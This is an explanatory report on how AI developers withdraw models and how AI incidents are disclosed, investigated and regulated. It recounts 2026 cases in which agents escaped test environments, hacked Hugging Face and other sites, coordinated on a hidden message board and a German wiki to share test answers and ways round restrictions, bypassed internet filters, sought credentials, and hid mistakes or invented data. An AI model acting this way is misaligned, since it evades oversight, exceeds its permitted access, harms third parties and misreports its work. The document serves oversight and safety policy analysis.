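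OpenAI kept releasing models through the autumn, when it also paused some training. GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra followed, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November. By 17 November the research group Epoch AI had graded GPT-6.2 Astra on its own office tasks, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The public therefore had a newer Astra about seven weeks after OpenAI cancelled the previous one, which may have been enough time to fix the problem. But Barez's warning applies, and the most useful evidence of a fix would be results from deception tests that OpenAI had not used in training, preferably run by one of its new assessors.

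### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that hosts its own model can respond to a fault in several ways. The mildest is to change the system prompt, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night. This takes minutes but leaves the model unchanged, whereas a rollback replaces it.

The developer can also restrict access. The crudest way is to switch off the model's replies, as xAI did with Grok. The developer can instead block one feature or limit the model to selected customers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released some models to chosen partners first, which makes a later withdrawal easier because fewer people depend on the model.

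Retiring a model removes it permanently, and users may object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman agreed to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

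GPT-4o's defenders valued its warmth, but OpenAI's April update had shown how easily warmth could become flattery. Unlike a carmaker recalling a faulty brake, an AI developer withdrawing a model may have to persuade users who love the fault, and the users most attached to the model may be the ones it affects most. Warning users early and keeping the old model available for a short, fixed period would make the loss easier to bear, but would be a poor choice if the model were dangerous.

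A clinic that has spent months checking how a model summarises patients' notes has to repeat the checks when the developer retires that model, because the new one may make different mistakes. Retiring a model for safety reasons can therefore push customers into a hurried change of their own. A developer that keeps a retired model's weights could restore it if the replacement turned out to be worse. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

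### Acting before the weights are public

None of these remedies works once people have downloaded a model's weights, so the developer has to prevent problems before it publishes them.

Developers can test a model by using it as an attacker would. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one further in biology and hacking to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. They concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the method, and OpenAI published which of METR's recommendations it had followed and why. OpenAI also reviewed METR's article before publication and had it remove a reference to a confidential draft, although METR said its conclusions did not change. Such a test may underestimate the danger if real attackers are more capable than the researchers imitating them,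 and attackers will have years to improve their methods on the same weights.

Another way is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. The effect was probably small because a model can learn much of what hacking requires from ordinary programming material, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells partly for writing code.

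Filtering training data may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with safeguards added later, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

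Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model or removed more material. A longer interval would give outside testers time to try retraining the model, and would let the developer see how people misuse the hosted version while it can still change the weights that people will download.

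## How AI incidents are reported and investigated

Users noticed the faults in GPT-4o and Grok almost at once. But several of the more serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, where no users could notice them. The public could learn of these only from the developer or from an outsider who found traces of them. For OpenAI's incidents that year, the public learned of them between about a week and almost a year after they happened.

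### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. They reached a limited amount of private data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the agents had also hacked four other services.

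OpenAI says it disclosed the breach the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), though it may be counting from the day it understood what had happened. Axios was covering the story by 23 July, so the public waited two weeks at most. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose models. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published its own investigation.

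OpenAI had been slower to notice what its agents were doing. On 5 August its staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored agents closely, but only in its "highest risk workloads".

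### Two reports from outside testers

OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents on 4 August, both of which outside testers had found.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began a hacking exercise with AI agents on 25 July. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what else they could use it for. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They counted 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and another developer's models for the rest. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

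Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to run its exercise offline, but a wrong setting left it connected to the internet. The exercise's imaginary target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that website. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and the public heard within a week.

These disclosures were quick partly because two organisations knew about each incident. OpenAI could not have kept the British incident quiet for long, since the institute was publishing its own account.

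### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale and three co-authors published evidence that, in an earlier episode, OpenAI's agents had been using a nearly abandoned German wiki to share answers to web research tasks and ways around their restrictions. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found about 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

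The agents first wrote to the wiki on 24 May. A moderator spotted them in June and began deleting their pages. On 21 June someone using OpenAI's network started browsing the site, and the posts stopped the next day. That is strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI's staff knew by then, 75 days before the public did. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had covered it, and did not say when it had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

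OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, its word for models acting against people's intentions, as a research question to discuss in system cards and papers. The Hugging Face breach had gone to OpenAI's security staff, who had an established procedure for disclosure. This is a believable account of how the company worked, but the wiki belonged to somebody else, and its moderator had to clean up without knowing what he was dealing with. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't cover why it left the wiki episode out of its reply to members of Congress on 31 August. Representative Pat Ryan said they had asked whether the company knew of any similar cases.

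Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. That is hard to judge. The attack began only seventeen days after the last wiki posts, and if OpenAI's staff knew about the wiki in June, the company already had reason to look for other message boards. Disclosure would have helped mainly by giving outsiders a reason to insist that it look.

Independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six more cases, which OpenAI itself disclosed on 16 September. In some, models hid mistakes or invented missing data. In others, they looked for credentials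 they were not supposed to have, uploaded files to public sites, or communicated between training environments that should have been isolated.

| Incident | Who found or disclosed it | When it happened | When the public knew | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI disclosed it | 9–13 July | By 23 July | 2 weeks |
| British test | UK AI Security Institute, on 28 July | From 25 July | 4 August | 10 days |
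| Irregular's test | Irregular | By 29 July | 4 August | 6 days after it told OpenAI |
| German wiki | A moderator, then outside researchers | From 24 May | 4 September | 103 days |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | May | 11 September | About 4 months |
| Six further cases | OpenAI disclosed them | From October 2025 | 16 September | About 11 months |

### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

OpenAI announced a new procedure along with the six cases:

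1. Any employee may flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams.
2. The teams decide how much investigation it needs. If it is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is twelve. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer.
3. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating. Security and legal obligations can delay the details.
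4. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

OpenAI says it will favour disclosure even when it isn't sure that an incident matters. That is the right policy for near misses, because their importance often becomes clear only later. It also means OpenAI doesn't have to decide under pressure, case by case, whether to admit something embarrassing.

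The weakest part of OpenAI's procedure is how it handles larger investigations. OpenAI expects most of these to be complex cases involving third parties, as the wiki and Hugging Face incidents did, so the outsiders who most need a warning may wait longest for a full account. An early notice would largely solve this, but OpenAI has said only that it may issue one. The procedure also gives an overruled employee nobody outside the company to turn to.

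OpenAI met the six-day limit in an early test. A research model got around its internet restrictions on Sunday 20 September, and OpenAI's report was public by the following Sunday. But OpenAI was still catching up on older cases. In June one of its agents had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health insurance statistics, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the authorities heard of it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records.

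### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI used its stop authority twice in two months. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, its first training pause for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach and the concern about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability that also delayed the model's release. The company's largest planned training runs stayed on hold after the two weeks.

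To restart, a team had to move its work into a more secure computing environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many jobs were still waiting to move, and that safety research had priority. OpenAI estimated that the new safeguards would add 20% to the computing cost of parts of its training. It also set a rule that monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and that staff had to pause the job if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

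The escape of 20 September tested the rule a month later. The model had found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and used it to ask an outside chatbot a research question. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of OpenAI's staff acknowledged it three minutes later, whereas nobody at Knight Capital had read the warning emails. But the automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, staff should have paused it within about half an hour of the alert.

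OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until 1 October. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that its repairs worked and done more testing in which people or models try to break the defences. It abandoned training the model that had escaped and planned to start a new run.

Several changes followed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if the system fails, a fail-safe that the signalling at Wenzhou lacked. OpenAI wrote in November that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI published safety-case guidelines that cover technical safeguards, how staff run the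 training, and the investigation of incidents.

The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job. If staff had made that decision as soon as they acknowledged the alert on 20 September, the new system would have ended the episode after about 19 minutes instead of almost three hours. If they had taken two hours to decide, it would have saved very little time.

Both pauses were expensive and are good evidence that OpenAI will stop work when it is worried enough. But OpenAI wrote the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. SpaceX also investigates its own failed launches, but it needs the FAA's agreement before it flies again. No American agency had a similar role in OpenAI's restart.

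Anthropic did not pause. In August, according to Axios, it argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic has admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### Whether basic security would have been enough

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think ordinary precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. The details mostly support this view. Irregular had connected its test to the internet by mistake, and the model then exploited a basic weakness in the website. The British institute had left its agents online without clear limits. OpenAI had a gap in its filter and did not watch most of its agents closely. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, partly accepted the criticism, telling Axios that the causes were both inadequate controls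 and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

However, security controls restrict what a model can reach, not what it tries to do. A model needs no internet connection to hide a mistake or invent a missing figure, as GPT-5.6 Sol did during its training. After release, customers deliberately give agents access to email, files and websites, because the agents would be of little use without it. Better isolation would have prevented much of the harm in 2026, but it does least for agents already in use.

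### Who notices, and what the databases miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents it examined. These incidents occurred in commercial services, where customers can report faults that the monitors miss. A model in training has no customers, so if its monitors caught the same 61.7% and nobody else was looking, almost four incidents in ten would go unnoticed. The real proportion could be higher or lower, because monitors for training are designed to detect different problems and because the study could count only incidents somebody had noticed.

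To find out how often AI goes wrong, people commonly use the AI Incident Database or the AI Incidents Monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both depend mainly on news reports, which missed most of California's collisions even though these happened on public streets, and which miss far more of what happens inside laboratories. A database built from news could not have included the wiki before 4 September, or any of OpenAI's six cases before 16 September.

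It would then have shown a sudden cluster of incidents that had happened over eleven months. A reader might conclude that AI became much more dangerous in September 2026, when the main change that month was in disclosure. Researchers can partly correct this by recording both when each event happened and when it became public, but they cannot correct for a developer that discloses nothing, because its record would show no incidents.

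### What the law requires

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for a report | Applies from | OpenAI incidents of 2026 it would have caught |
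|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most serious or widespread cases | December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 15 days, 10 after a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Hugging Face; the wiki and RubyGems are in doubt |
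| California's SB 53 | The most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 | Probably none |
| New York's RAISE Act | The most advanced models of large developers | 72 hours | January 2027 | None, because it was not yet in force |

The guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* sets out the best-known deadlines, which are in Article 73 of the Act. Article 73 also forbids companies to alter a system in ways that could spoil the evidence. When the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* appeared in 2025, the reporting duty was due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into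 regulated products such as lifts. OpenAI's experimental agents were not high-risk systems in this sense, so Article 73 would not have covered them even without the delay.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the relevant European rule for OpenAI, sets no reporting deadline in days, according to the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The deadlines come from the code of practice, which is voluntary and which OpenAI has signed. The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one excuse for delaying a report.

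*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Officials and journalists have given inconsistent accounts of whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, The Brussels Times, 2026), which Nolan took to mean a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Euractiv, 2026) said that OpenAI had reported neither the wiki nor RubyGems. OpenAI may have sent something that the Commission did not count as a formal report. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the code's deadlines did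 not cover an event of this kind.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's own compliance framework covers the models it has released, but it covers models used internally only in some cases.

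California's law requires a report if a loss of control over a model causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. Under one clause that does not depend on harm, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone could argue that the wiki met that description, but Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws would not have covered these events. New York's list of incidents is similar to California's, so an earlier start would probably have made little difference.

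Under all these laws, the report goes to a government office, which does not have to publish it. OpenAI's voluntary procedure is more useful to the public in that respect, although OpenAI can change it at any time.

### The gap on near misses

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that one purpose of reporting is to create an early warning system. Yet the Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers only events that lead to death, serious damage or another listed harm, so these reports can help prevent only later harm.

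This leaves out incidents like the wiki, which did little damage. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a message board in much the same way, to share methods of cheating on a test. If the law had required OpenAI to report the wiki within 15 days, and if its staff understood what they were looking at on 21 June, the deadline would have been 6 July, three days before the attack began. A regulator could hardly have intervened in three days. But OpenAI would have had to write down what had gone wrong and what it was doing about it, and somebody might have asked whether there were other message boards.

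The British institute counted 19 events in a single exercise, so if every near miss had to be reported, a large developer that runs tests all day could send a regulator thousands of reports a year, most of them trivial. The developer would also have a reason to look less hard for near misses. Aviation deals with this by requiring operators to report accidents, while letting pilots report the much more common near misses in confidence.

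### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

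The FAA responded by creating a reporting system and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of something that went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone the sender for details. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender, so NASA keeps no record of who sent the report. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or the manufacturer. The other reports go into a database that anyone can search.

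In return, the FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it usually waives the penalty if a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. This protection does not extend to crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, because some people file mainly to protect themselves and others never file, but the reports are very useful for finding problems such as a confusing chart or a badly placed switch.

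An AI version could take reports from developers' staff and outside testers. It would give employees who had been overruled somewhere to report their concerns, and would let one company learn from another's near miss, which TWA could not do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares such systems in several industries and finds that proposals for AI often conflict because they have different purposes. A system for learning works best if it promises confidentiality, but holding companies to account requires naming them.

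Confidentiality would also be harder to provide than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report is hard to trace once the pilot's name is removed. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and people in the field might recognise the company, and perhaps the team, from a description of an unusual incident. Laws against dismissing people who report incidents would therefore matter more than removing their names. In 2010, launch companies declined to join a voluntary system for sharing lessons, and AI developers, which compete at least as fiercely, might do the same.

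### Independent accident investigation

After a serious air accident, an agency independent of the airline and its regulator leads the investigation. In the United States this is the NTSB, which also investigated the Miami bridge collapse. Under international rules, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Investigators secure the wreckage and the flight recorders. The manufacturer and the airline take part but do not write the conclusions. The investigators should publish early findings within about a month and aim to finish within a year. Their recommendations are not binding, but the FAA must respond publicly to each one it receives from the NTSB.

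The United States tried something similar for software with the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022. The board examined major security failures and published a report in 2024 that severely criticised Microsoft. It could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The government dismissed all the members in January 2025, before the board had become permanent.

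An AI investigator would need the power to demand logs, and developers would have to be required to keep them. Logs are the closest thing AI has to a flight recorder, and the wiki researchers got as far as they did only because the site had preserved its deleted pages. The investigator would also need staff who understand the models but don't depend on the developers for money, and such people are scarce. Bringing in the companies, as the NTSB did in Miami, would help, but it would make the investigation somewhat less independent.

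METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach came closest to this in 2026. Its main weakness was that it covered only events from 26 June, four days after the wiki went quiet. Mowshowitz says OpenAI excluded the earlier episode. By 5 August, OpenAI staff had said publicly that the agents had been cooperating for months before the attack. An investigator who could choose the dates would have had good reason to start in May.
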